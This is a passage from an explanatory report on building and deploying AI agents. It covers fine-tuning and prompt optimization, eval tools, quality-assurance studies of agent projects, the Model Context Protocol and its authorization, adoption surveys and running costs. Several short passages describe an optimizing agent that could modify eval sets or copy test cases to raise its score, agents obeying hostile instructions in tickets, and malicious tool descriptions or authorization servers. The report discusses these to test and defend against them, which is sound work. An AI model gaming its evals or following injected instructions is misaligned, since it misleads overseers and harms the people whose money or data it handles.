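Reinforcement fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and does not require changing the prompt. The model attempts tasks many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In October 2025 OpenAI began letting customers in a private test of its reinforcement fine-tuning service write their own graders and train a model to call the customers' own tools at the right time.

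Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with a common form of reinforcement learning on six tasks, including mathematics and questions that require several searches. GEPA scored 6 percent higher on average and needed up to 35 times fewer attempts, probably in part because reinforcement learning receives only a single number per attempt, while GEPA's second model can use error messages. The comparison used a small open model, Qwen3 8B, and none of the tasks involved customer support, so the results are only indirect evidence for the shop.

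The shop could read an optimized prompt and delete a bad rule from it, which it can't do with weights. But both methods improve only what the grader measures. If the grader checks only the payment record, run C gets full marks and neither method will correct it.

A prompt can also fit the training tasks too closely. In an experiment in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent rewriting prompts noticed that subject-specific additions could help on training tasks but hurt on validation tasks, and spent the rest of the run removing them. The instructions for the optimizing agent in *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) forbid it to modify the eval set or copy test cases into the prompt, either of which would raise the score without improving the agent.

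OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs after January 6, 2027. Customers can keep using a fine-tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model. Tessl, a software vendor, reports that Google Cloud still offers managed fine-tuning for Gemini and that Amazon Bedrock still offers it for Claude.

### What the platforms offer

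OpenAI is closing its Evals product and recommends Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, as a replacement. In March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring the tool's maker. Evals kept tests and results in OpenAI's dashboard, whereas Promptfoo keeps the tests in a file that developers can store with the agent's code and run automatically on every change. According to the migration guide from OpenAI (2026), customers need to recreate their evals by hand and should validate any recreated grader before relying on it. Promptfoo promises to maintain the open-source version and to keep supporting other companies' models, which matters to developers who want to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's.

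OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) automates most of the cycle. Its sample agent examines a fictional company for sale, using 24 files that sometimes conflict. For instance, the board's presentation lists annual recurring revenue as $43.0 million, while the finance department's figure is $36.9 million. The agent produces five traces, and a person and a model comment on them. A model turns the comments into Promptfoo evals, a program called HALO ranks possible changes to the harness, and Codex can then make the changes. OpenAI suggests that a developer approve each change at first. That seems wise, because by default the same model, GPT-5.5, runs the agent, comments on its traces, writes the evals and judges the results.

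Gerstenhaber and Bachman describe Google's Agent Simulation, which tests an agent before launch with simulated customers and tools, and scores it on task success and safety. The shop could test its agent on a thousand simulated angry customers without moving any money. After launch, Google's Agent Evaluation scores whole conversations from live traffic, and Agent Optimizer groups similar failures and suggests new instructions. Gerstenhaber and Bachman don't report how often the automatic scores match human judgment, so a company using them would need to check a sample, as Nubank did. Anthropic's guide points developers to other companies' tools, such as Braintrust and LangSmith.

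### What developers test and what they miss

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Reviewers searched the code, documentation and tests for the actions each agent could take, the controls on those actions, and the tests of both.

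The reviewers found ordinary software tests, such as a check that a tool reads its arguments correctly, in 137 projects (87.3 percent). They found security or safety tests in 95 projects (60.5 percent) and evals, benchmarks or similar exercises in 78 (49.7 percent). Only 8 projects (5.1 percent) tested for prompt injection or similar attacks.

Controls were more common than attack tests, but they had gaps. Of the 148 projects whose agents could affect the host computer through commands, 103 had some form of sandbox. In 152 projects, agents could gain similar powers by several routes, so a check on one route might not cover another. Dai and colleagues recommend that each powerful action have a test that fails if someone removes its protection. For example, the shop's test could request a $500 refund and fail if the payment code pays it.

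These counts show that a control or test exists, not that it works. Public code also doesn't show the protections a company applies on its own servers, and closed commercial agents may be tested quite differently.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for agent loops that have no reliable way to end. Their program analyzed the code of 6,549 projects without running it and flagged 74 possible cases. Manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The most common patterns were unlimited retries after an error (17 cases), unlimited tool calls (16) and agents that could exchange messages indefinitely (14). In one virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, when the model returned an empty reply, the harness added a corrective message and tried again, with no limit on attempts.

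The main danger is cost, which was a risk in 65 of the 68 cases and grows quickly because every pass resends the whole history. Most agent frameworks have a setting that limits the number of passes, but developers had left it out or put it where it didn't cover the loop.

Fewer than 1 percent of the projects had a confirmed case. That figure is a minimum, because the reviewers later found seven cases the program had missed. Ordinary evals may miss the fault too, since a retry loop does no harm until something keeps failing. A better test gives the agent a tool that always returns an error and checks that the run ends.

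### Why ordinary scores say little about attacks

An average score measures performance only on the tasks the developer chose. Suppose the shop's agent passes 490 of 500 ordinary tickets, or 98 percent. An agent that obeys every hostile instruction can get the same score as one that ignores them all, because none of these tickets contains a hostile instruction. Adding five hostile tickets barely helps if the developer looks only at the average, since an agent that fails all five still scores 97 percent.

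Attackers also choose their messages and can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A 1 percent failure rate might be excellent for answering questions about parcels, but it would be poor protection for a tool that pays out money.

Attack tests therefore need a separate score, usually the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts under stated conditions. A fixed set of attacks can make an agent look safer than it is, because a developer may fix those examples without fixing the underlying weakness. Attack competitions, where people keep inventing new approaches, are closer to what a deployed agent will face.

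## How do agents connect to outside tools and data?

The shop wrote its agent's three tools itself, but some useful information belongs to other companies. To judge the claim about the cracked kettle, for example, the agent could check whether the delivery company recorded a damaged box. The main agent toolkits connect agents to outside tools and data through the open Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data through MCP.

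### Why a shared protocol helps

Without a shared protocol, developers need a separate connector for every combination of application and tool, so *M* applications and *N* tools need *M* × *N* connectors. With a shared protocol, developers implement it once for each application and each tool, for a total of *M* + *N* implementations. For 10 applications and 100 tools, that means 110 implementations instead of 1,000 connectors.

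According to Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025), MCP began when David Soria Parra grew frustrated at constantly copying code between Claude's desktop application and his code editor and pitched the idea of a protocol to his colleague Justin Spahr-Summers. They based the design on the Language Server Protocol, which lets one program that understands a programming language work with many different editors.

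MCP doesn't reduce the work for everyone. The shop has one agent and three tools, so it needs three connectors without MCP and four implementations with it, one for the agent and one for each tool. It benefits only when other people have already built most of these. The agent SDKs include the application's side of the protocol, and a delivery company can publish one server for all its customers. Linear has done this for its project-tracking software. Its head of engineering, Tom Moor, told Cloudflare's Carey (2026), in *The next generation of MCP*, that "we built our server once" and that it works with whatever AI application a customer uses.

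MCP standardizes messages but not the meaning of the data they carry. One delivery company might record a parcel as delivered when it reaches a locker, and another only when the customer collects it. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Lisowski (2026) lists the meaning of data among the problems MCP leaves unsolved, along with governance and the coordination of several agents.

### One exchange, message by message

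An MCP exchange involves a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application, including its harness. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that communicates only with that server. The server can run on the same computer as the host or be a remote service.

Suppose the delivery company's server offers a tool for tracking parcels. The table follows one use of it.

| Step | What the message contains | What the model receives |
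|---|---|---|
| The client requests a list of tools | The name of the operation, `tools/list` | Nothing |
| The server returns the list | Each tool's name, description and permitted arguments, and how long the list stays valid | The names, descriptions and arguments, which the harness puts in the prompt |
| The model produces a tool call | The tracking tool's name and the kettle's parcel number | Its own call, which stays in the context |
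| The client sends the call to the server | The operation `tools/call`, with the same name and number | Nothing further |
| The server returns the result | "Delivered Tuesday, outer box damaged" | That text |

This looks the same to the model as a call to one of the shop's own tools, and errors such as an invalid parcel number also come back as tool results.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets the principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The delivery company therefore receives a parcel number, not the customer's complaint. But the model fills in the tool call's arguments and could copy part of the complaint into them. For this reason, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), another part of the specification, recommends that applications show users what a tool call contains before sending it and always let a person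 refuse a call. An application can follow the protocol without doing either.

Servers can label their tools to help applications decide when to ask for approval. In an example from a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post, an agent is cleaning up old files. The application might let a tool marked as read-only run immediately but display the list of files before running one marked as destructive. The labels may be false, so applications must ignore them unless they come from a trusted server. Tool descriptions raise the same problem, because whoever runs a connected server writes them and they become part of the agent's prompt.

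### The July 2026 version

The Model Context Protocol (2026) project published a new version of its specification on July 28, 2026. The main change made the protocol stateless, so a server no longer has to keep track of earlier messages to process the next one.

Under the previous version, from November 2025, a remote connection began with a handshake in which the client and server exchanged their protocol versions and capabilities. The server could then issue a session identifier, which the client had to include in every later request. This worked well on a single computer but badly for large services, which run many copies of the server. Either the load balancer, which distributes requests among the copies, had to keep sending each client to the copy that held its session, or all the copies had to share a database of sessions.

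If the delivery company ran ten copies of its server, it had to let a copy's sessions finish or move them elsewhere before switching that copy off for an update. If a copy crashed, its clients might have to reconnect. Google ran into these limits when it deployed MCP servers across its cloud, and helped found the working group that redesigned this part of the protocol.

The new version has no handshake and no session. Each request includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any of the ten copies can answer it. A client can still ask for a server's capabilities in advance but doesn't have to. The company can add copies when demand rises and remove them afterward, as it would with an ordinary website.

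Some tasks still involve several related calls. If the agent opens a damage claim with the delivery company, the server can return a claim number, which the model then includes in later calls. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project argued in its May announcement of the release candidate that this often works better than a hidden session, because the model can pass the number from one tool to another. But the number is part of the context, so compaction could remove it. A caller who knows a claim number also may not have a right to the claim, so the server should check for that right on every call.

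Two smaller changes help with heavy traffic. Every web request must now include the operation and the tool's name in its headers, the short labels that precede the main content. A company could use these to limit calls to its refund tool without opening each message. The server rejects a request if its headers and content don't match. Lists of tools now come with an expiry time and should keep the same order. A stable order also saves money by helping providers reuse earlier computation.

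### Questions, long tasks and screens

A tool sometimes needs information from a person before it can finish. Carey's example is a billing tool that needs confirmation before it issues a refund. Servers used to send such questions over a connection that stayed open while the person decided. Now the server replies with a question and a record of its progress. The application asks the person, then sends the original call again with the answer and the record. Any copy of the server can handle this second call. A server can send questions only while it is processing a request, so a user should never get a prompt unrelated to what the agent is doing.

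An extension called Tasks handles slow operations, such as a refund through a payment company, which Google notes can take 10 to 60 seconds. Extensions are optional additions that can change without a new version of the core protocol. With Tasks, the server can immediately return an identifier for the job, and the client checks on its progress later. McCaffrey (2026), a Microsoft engineer and one of MCP's core maintainers, points out in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* that a client can store this identifier and resume checking after a crash.

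Tasks reduces the risk of refunding the kettle twice but doesn't remove it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), if a client's connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client can no longer resume that reply and must send the call again as a new request. If the first call had already started the refund, the second could start another.

MCP Apps, another extension, lets a server supply an interactive screen, such as a form for a damage claim, instead of plain text. The application displays the screen in a sandboxed frame, which isolates it from the rest of the page. Tools declare their screens in advance so the application can review them. When a user clicks a button on a screen, the click goes through the same consent and logging steps as a tool call.

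The new version breaks some existing programs. To keep that from becoming normal, the maintainers have adopted a rule that they must announce a feature's removal at least twelve months in advance. The first features to be phased out under this rule include Sampling, which lets a server use the application's model, and Roots, which tells a server which folders it may work with. Both still work, but new programs shouldn't adopt them. The rule also covers security changes, so an older, weaker method can remain in use for a year after its replacement appears.

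### Who may use which server

The delivery company's server must check that a request comes from the shop. It can require an access token, a string of characters that proves the holder may do certain things, usually for a limited time.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a client gets an access token. If the client sends a request without a token, the server refuses it and returns the location of the right authorization server, which handles logins and issues tokens. The shop's manager logs in through a browser and approves the connection. The client then receives a token and attaches it to every later request. The token covers only certain actions, such as reading tracking records, and the client needs a new one if the agent also has to file claims. The specification recommends least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. These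 steps follow OAuth, the standard behind the screens where users allow one website to use their account on another.

A token must also work at only one server. Suppose the shop's agent connects to both the delivery company and a payment company, and each accepts the other's tokens. A dishonest employee at the delivery company could then take the token sent with any tracking request and use it to move the shop's money. MCP requires the client to name the intended server when it requests a token, and each server to reject tokens issued for any other. A server also may not pass a client's token to another system. This rule helps prevent the confused deputy problem, in which a program with authority is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority.

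These protections work only if developers implement them. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, reports that many developers still leave out both the client's step, mandatory since June 2025, and the server's check.

The new version adds a check on the issuer, the authorization server that a login response comes from. An agent with many connections may deal with several authorization servers, and a malicious one could get the client to send it a code or token that a legitimate one issued. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) calls this a mix-up attack. To prevent it, the client records which authorization server it chose and compares that name with the one in the response. If they differ, the client stops before sending the code.

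Under the specification, clients must compare the name if it is present, but authorization servers only "should" include it. If a server neither includes the name nor has announced that it will, the client continues without the check. McCaffrey's claim that this mandatory check "closes an entire class of mix-up attacks" is therefore too strong. The maintainers expect a future version to require the name, and only then would the check cover every login.

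The Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension lets a firm control who may use which MCP server through its identity provider, the system its staff already use to log in, so that employees don't each have to approve every connection separately. In Claude, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), an administrator authorizes a server once, employees get access through their existing groups, and the connection is ready when they first log in. The shop could give its refund staff, but not its marketing department, access to the payment company's server.

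This controls which people and programs can reach a server, but not whether a particular call is sensible. For example, a request to refund the wrong customer can carry a valid token. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* lists several things the specification still leaves to each firm, including the identity of the agent itself, permission for individual requests, and audit records. Tigera sells security software, so it has an interest in pointing out gaps. But its list is consistent with Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), which describes the changes as established OAuth practice applied to agents, not a new system of control.

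### Akamai's warning

A month before the new version came out, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of Akamai, which sells security services for websites and for MCP, warned in *The New MCP Specification* that this version would leave more of the security work to developers. They also acknowledge that it removes some old risks, since there is no longer a session identifier for an attacker to steal and servers can't send users prompts at arbitrary times. They give it too much credit for strict login requirements, because authorization is still optional in MCP and, as Tabata notes, earlier versions already used the same OAuth framework.

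Zavodchik and colleagues are mainly concerned about the information that servers now hand to clients and later get back. For example, when a refund tool pauses for confirmation, the record of its progress goes to the client. When the record comes back, the server must check that nobody has changed it and that it belongs to the caller. According to Zavodchik and colleagues, the specification warns developers about this but doesn't prescribe a method. Servers also shouldn't accept a client's description of itself in a request as proof of identity.

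The extensions also add to developers' responsibilities. The screens in MCP Apps bring the ordinary security problems of web pages into AI applications, and the sandboxed frame contains only some of them. Tasks let a client easily start work that uses a lot of the server's resources, so developers need to set limits.

Zavodchik and colleagues describe possible weaknesses rather than actual attacks, and their employer sells a remedy. SecurityWeek adds that the increased exposure is in the servers developers build on the protocol, not in the protocol itself. But the basic argument is sound, because developers still have to connect one step of a refund with the next when the protocol has no sessions. Web developers have long handled the same problem by cryptographically signing data before it leaves the server, so that they can detect any later change. An experienced team will probably do this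 routinely, but a small team that used to rely on the protocol's sessions may not realize that it now has to connect the steps itself.

### Governance and adoption

Anthropic released MCP as open source in November 2024, with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other systems (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). In December 2025, it gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that looks after the Linux kernel and many other open-source projects. Anthropic founded the fund with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The eight top-level members also include Amazon's cloud division, Google and Microsoft. Top-level membership costs $350,000, according to Willison's *Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported having 305 member organizations by October 2026.

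The transfer makes it harder for Anthropic to close the standard or favor its own products, which matters to competitors that build on it. It had less effect on daily decisions. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* states that the project's maintainers would stay in charge under the same governance model. Soria Parra, a lead maintainer, still works at Anthropic, but the core maintainers also include people from Microsoft and OpenAI. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 people have contributed to the project.

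The most common measure of MCP's adoption is downloads of its SDKs. Anthropic reported more than 97 million downloads a month in December 2025, counting the Python and TypeScript versions. In July 2026 it reported over 400 million, while the MCP project reported close to half a billion for its main SDKs on the same day. By November the figure had passed 700 million, according to an Anthropic statement reported in *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026).

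Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, because automated systems may fetch the same library every time they rebuild a program. Counts of tool calls are closer to actual use. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level, though this may partly reflect a low starting point. Austin Parker, director of AI strategy at the software-monitoring company Honeycomb, said in the project's release announcement that agents make nearly 20 percent of the interactive queries Honeycomb receives each month.

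The number of MCP servers has grown too. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers in December 2025, and Claude's directory grew from over 75 servers that month to over 950 by July 2026. These numbers come from organizations that promote MCP, but they all suggest that adoption is growing, and the support of competing companies is good evidence that MCP has become the usual way to connect agents to tools. The counts don't measure how many servers are well made or safe.

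### Skills, AGENTS.md and Agent2Agent

MCP gives an agent access to a tool, but the agent may also need instructions on how a particular firm wants the tool used, which skills can supply. Each skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, starts with a name and a short description, followed by the full text. The folder can also hold scripts and reference documents. The shop could write a skill for damaged deliveries with instructions to check the tracking record, ask for a photograph and then open a claim. Faisal reports that Anthropic also introduced a feature called Skills over MCP in November 2026.

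AGENTS.md, a simpler convention for coding agents, is a text file in a software project that explains, for example, how to build the program and which tests to run. OpenAI released the format in August 2025, and more than 60,000 open-source projects had adopted it by December, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), which now looks after it. Because many coding agents read the same file, a project doesn't need separate instructions for each. Skills and AGENTS.md files, like the rest of the prompt, guide the agent but can't enforce a rule.

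The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, connects agents to other agents. Each agent publishes an agent card, which describes what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent can then send it a task, answer its questions and receive the result, without access to its prompt or tools. If the delivery company had a claims agent, the shop's agent could ask it for compensation for the kettle. The claims agent might request a photograph, apply the delivery company's own rules and offer $20. With MCP, the shop's agent would instead call the delivery company's individual tools and work out the steps itself.

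## Do these platforms make it easier for firms to build agents?

To build and run an agent, a firm needs engineering time, specialist design skill and infrastructure. To be fit for real use, the agent must also work reliably, have access to the firm's data and have approval from the people who answer for its mistakes. Platforms remove much of the infrastructure work and help firms reach a first working version sooner. They help less with making the agent fit for real use, where practitioners report the most trouble.

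### Engineering time

Vendors publicize large speedups. Ramp credited OpenAI's Agent Builder with cutting its iteration cycles by 70 percent and getting an agent live in two sprints (short, fixed periods of work) instead of two quarters. LY Corporation, a Japanese internet company, told OpenAI that it had built and run its first multi-agent workflow in under two hours. Anthropic advertises Managed Agents as a way to reach production "10x faster", but some of its customers report more modest results. Rakuten deployed each of its specialist agents within about a week, and another customer, whose agent prepares people for meetings, reported a threefold speedup.

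The vendors chose these testimonials, and a customer whose project took a year would be unlikely to appear in a launch announcement. None of the testimonials has a comparison group. Ramp presumably didn't build the same agent twice, so its "two quarters" is an estimate of how long the work would have taken without the platform. The times also cover different amounts of work, since LY Corporation's two hours ended with a first run and Ramp's two sprints ended with an agent in use.

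Independent researchers have found that many experienced teams don't use ready-made frameworks. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in use or being piloted. Seventeen had written their own harness and called the model directly. They did so because they wanted a close fit with their own systems, found the basic loop easy to write, or worked under company rules that banned certain outside libraries. Frameworks were more common in the accompanying survey of 86 deployed systems, where 61 percent of those who answered the question used one.

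Writing the loop is probably not the main expense, or more teams would have used the free code. But Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI opened their hosted services. They also began with large technology companies in their professional network. Such companies have engineers to spare, so a small firm could reasonably choose differently.

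*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 people at 12 organizations between February and May 2026, and a later survey of 80 more, all of whom build agents for software engineering. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees said that writing the software had become faster, and none said it had become slower. But they credited coding agents, which most of them used to build their own products. Much of the effort had moved to reviewing code and evaluating the agent's behavior, though one participant said that writing code had never been the slow part.

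This limits how much time any toolkit can save. If coding takes 30 percent of a project, a toolkit that halves coding time shortens the project by 15 percent. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees also lacked a trustworthy way to tell whether their agent's output was good, a problem that a faster start doesn't solve.

### Specialist skill

Visual builders and plain-language instructions let people who don't program make agents, and some firms have encouraged this on a large scale. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), the American bank BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform, which supports more than 125 live uses of AI. One use may involve many agents, but the gap suggests that many of these agents are experiments or serve only the people who made them.

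Building an agent takes less skill than keeping it working. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent that legal staff at a large aerospace company built for themselves. Once it was handling sensitive work, someone asked how anyone would notice if it stopped working correctly and who would be told, and nobody knew. Its makers could treat it like a spreadsheet even though it depended on a model, documents and permissions that other people could change. An agent that loses access to one of its documents may keep answering questions without it.

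That is a single case, but bug reports from agent frameworks show the same kind of quiet failure. Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, collected 5,669 bug reports and 809 feature requests from five open-source frameworks: AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and MetaGPT. To compare these with older machine-learning frameworks, they sampled 1,000 bug reports, 250 from each framework except MetaGPT. In 76 percent of the sample, the software did the wrong thing, for example by returning a false result or none. It crashed in only 5.5 percent, compared with 51.4 percent for the older frameworks.

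The most common cause was misconfiguration, at 18.9 percent, and another 13.6 percent came from developers using the framework's functions incorrectly. Together, these mistakes account for about a third of the reports. A specialist might spot one from a strange trace, whereas a beginner would see an agent that appears to work. A hosted service should prevent some of these mistakes, because the customer has less to configure. Zhu and colleagues didn't study the AI laboratories' own SDKs, and counts of reports can't show how often a framework fails.

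### Infrastructure

Platforms help most clearly with infrastructure, because a hosted service takes over considerable work that a firm would otherwise have to do itself. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 conference talks that practitioners gave between September 2024 and September 2025. Many teams had expected rapid progress after a promising start, then ran into unstable tools, missing features and parts that didn't fit together. Some had to write extra software to connect and monitor the parts.

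A hosted service replaces many of those parts with one vendor's set, but the firm still has to connect its own older systems. For five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, the requirements of existing systems, including security and compliance rules, limited what the agent could do or where the team could deploy it. MCP reduces this work. Su and colleagues found that mature MCP tools made adapting an existing system more attractive than building a new one.

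### Fitness for real use

When Pan and colleagues asked practitioners about their top development priority, 38 percent chose core technical performance, a category that includes reliability. Another 17 percent chose compliance, and 3 percent chose governance. The teams mostly made their agents reliable by limiting them. In 68 percent of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 74 percent relied on people to check the agent's output. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the main sequence of steps in advance.

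A platform can pause an agent for approval, but the firm must decide which steps need approval and find someone to give it. The firm must also know what a correct result looks like. One team's agent handled insurance approvals, and its mistakes were discovered only later, through financial losses or delays for patients, and no toolkit can reveal such mistakes sooner.

Giving agents access to data is partly a technical problem and partly a matter of deciding what they may read. Of the surveyed systems, 69 percent retrieved confidential data. Firms still have to make that decision themselves, but OpenAI's Frontier and similar products make it easier to enforce by letting an administrator set what each agent may read.

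Firms may even be growing more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on two surveys by the news site VentureBeat of organizations that use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75 percent either allowed some changes to live systems based on automated test results alone or planned to within a year. The share fell to 56 percent in August, but this is weak evidence of a trend, because part of the drop may come from differences in who responded. Even 56 percent is high, given how many practitioners don't trust their own tests.

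### Adoption and profit

If platforms had removed the main barriers, more firms should be running agents and earning something from them. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among respondents from organizations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent said their organizations were scaling agents, meaning that they had moved past pilots in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22 percent.

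Smaller firms have the fewest engineers and servers, so they should gain the most from a platform that supplies both. Their share didn't change, which suggests that something else was holding them back. However, the survey took place only a month or two after Managed Agents opened and before OpenAI's Agents API existed.

The effect on profit hasn't grown either. In the same survey, 37 percent attributed at least some operating profit to AI of any kind, about the same as in 2025, although 80 percent said AI had made them personally more productive. Only 6 percent credited AI with at least 5 percent of operating profit and described its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the rest. McKinsey sells advice on such redesigns, and successful firms may have more money to spend on them. But the pattern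 fits the interviews, in which writing software was seldom the hard part.

Larger surveys also show small effects so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Their firms used AI in 69 percent of cases, yet about nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a US Census Bureau survey with about 117,000 responding businesses and a response rate of around 10 percent. It estimated that roughly 18 percent of firms used AI in April 2026, and that 57 percent of those used it in three or fewer business functions. The Census figure is probably lower in part because it covers employers of every size. The results show that any large effect had yet to reach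 most firms, but they can't show that the platforms don't work, because neither survey separates agents from other AI and the executive survey's three-year window falls mostly before the current platforms.

### What one run costs

Running costs also affect whether an agent is worth building. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each step adds 2,000 tokens to the transcript, and the harness resends the whole transcript at each step. The model then processes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 input tokens, although the final transcript has only 40,000.

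Caching, which reuses earlier computation, makes the repeated part much cheaper. The agent writes each token to the cache once, at slightly above the normal price, and later steps read it back at a large discount. In this example, the agent writes 40,000 tokens and reads 380,000. The table uses list prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's list prices for GPT-6 Sol, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model.

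| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Normal input price per million tokens | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| 420,000 tokens without caching | $1.68 | $0.84 |
| Writing 40,000 tokens to the cache | $0.20 | $0.10 |
| Reading 380,000 tokens from the cache | $0.076 | $0.076 |
| Total input cost with caching | $0.276 | $0.176 |
| Saving | 84% | 79% |

If the model wrote 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each step, output would add $0.20 per run on Opus 5.5, nearly as much as all the cached input. Hosting on Managed Agents would add less than a cent to a five-minute run. At 10,000 runs a month, caching would cut the shop's input bill from $16,800 to $2,760.

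Caching saves less when the agent pauses for too long. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, so if the agent waits an hour for a manager's approval before its eleventh step, the harness has to write the whole transcript to the cache again, which adds about ten cents. The choice of model affects cost more than caching does. With Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, the same 420,000 tokens cost about four cents even without a cache, though a weaker model may need more steps or make more mistakes.

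The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed described these sums as negligible because they are small next to a professional's wages. They matter more to a shop that refunds $38 kettles. About 20 percent of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had limited their organization's use of AI, and about 10 percent said that these costs had limited its use of agents. Prices per token have fallen, but according to Tinkoff and colleagues, firms' token use has risen even faster.

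### Dependence on one provider

Building on a platform can save work at first but create work later if the vendor withdraws a product. Ramp and LY Corporation both praised Agent Builder, which OpenAI later decided to withdraw. They would have had to move any workflows they still had there, and that work should be counted when comparing Agent Builder with two quarters of ordinary development. OpenAI is also phasing out self-serve fine-tuning, and customers can't take a tuned model to another company.

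Hosted services also tie a firm to a model. Anthropic built Managed Agents only for Claude, and customers who buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's service can't use it. Anthropic argues that a harness should fit its model closely, because compaction, tool execution and caching work differently on Claude than on other models. That close fit is a good reason to use the service, but it would also make leaving harder.

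Firms that write their own harness have this dependence too. Their prompts and evals come to rely on how a particular model behaves, and some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because newer ones broke their agents. Lyu and colleagues use "change nothing, change everything" to describe a related problem, in which an agent behaves differently after the provider updates the model, even though the team hasn't changed its own code. With a hosted service, the provider adapts the harness to the new model, but the customer still has to rerun its evals, and the harness can change as well as the model.

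Open standards and open-source SDKs reduce some of this dependence. An MCP server for the shop's order database will work with another vendor's agent. If OpenAI stops developing its Agents SDK, developers can keep using the copies they have under the MIT license, and the SDK accepts other companies' models. However, switching models takes more work than connecting a new one. Of the feature requests that Zhu and colleagues studied, 15.7 percent asked for better support for different models, even though these frameworks don't belong to any one model maker. Incompatible changes to a framework's own interface caused 12 percent of the sampled bugs, so developers may have to migrate even when they use open-source code.

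Saved sessions, memories and hosted settings are harder to move than tool connections. A firm can make switching platforms easier by keeping its prompts, skills and evals in its own files, as many of the teams in Lyu and colleagues' study do, and by putting rules such as refund limits in its own software. It would still have to retest the agent after a move, but wouldn't have to work out again what the agent is supposed to do.

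### More agents built from the same parts

Easier building also means that people who aren't developers can make agents. If the shop's refund manager can set one up in an afternoon, she may give it access to the whole payment account because that works on the first try. A developer might do the same, but would be more likely to know why it is dangerous.

Even specialists often put security second. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed prioritized quality and correctness, and relied on restrictions such as read-only access for security. About half of the surveyed agents served the firm's own employees, which also keeps outsiders from using them, but agents for customers lack that protection. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said of known dangers that "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed".

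Many of these agents also share components. A flaw in a popular framework can affect every agent built on it, and an attacker who learns to exploit it can try the same method on thousands of firms. Each of the five frameworks that Zhu and colleagues studied had more than 30,800 stars on GitHub. When seventeen teams each use a different harness, a flaw in one is unlikely to exist in the same form in the others.

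But each of those teams has to find and fix its own flaws, and few outsiders will look for them. A shared component gets more scrutiny, and its maker can fix a flaw once for everyone. Anthropic's credential vault, for example, encrypts what it stores and releases it only in response to a signed request. A four-person company would be unlikely to build anything comparable, but it can use the vault through the hosted service.

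How well this works depends on how fixes reach the customer. A hosted service's provider can update the harness for all its customers at once, but with a library, every firm has to install the new version itself. If the employee who built an agent has moved to another department, the agent may never get the update, because nobody knows that installing it is their job.

On balance, sharing makes more sense for the components that every agent needs, such as sandboxes, credential storage and logins, because most firms would build worse versions themselves. Serious flaws are probably rarer in shared components, but a single one at a provider could expose many firms at once. Shared components also can't correct choices that differ from firm to firm, such as which tools an agent gets and how much money it may move.

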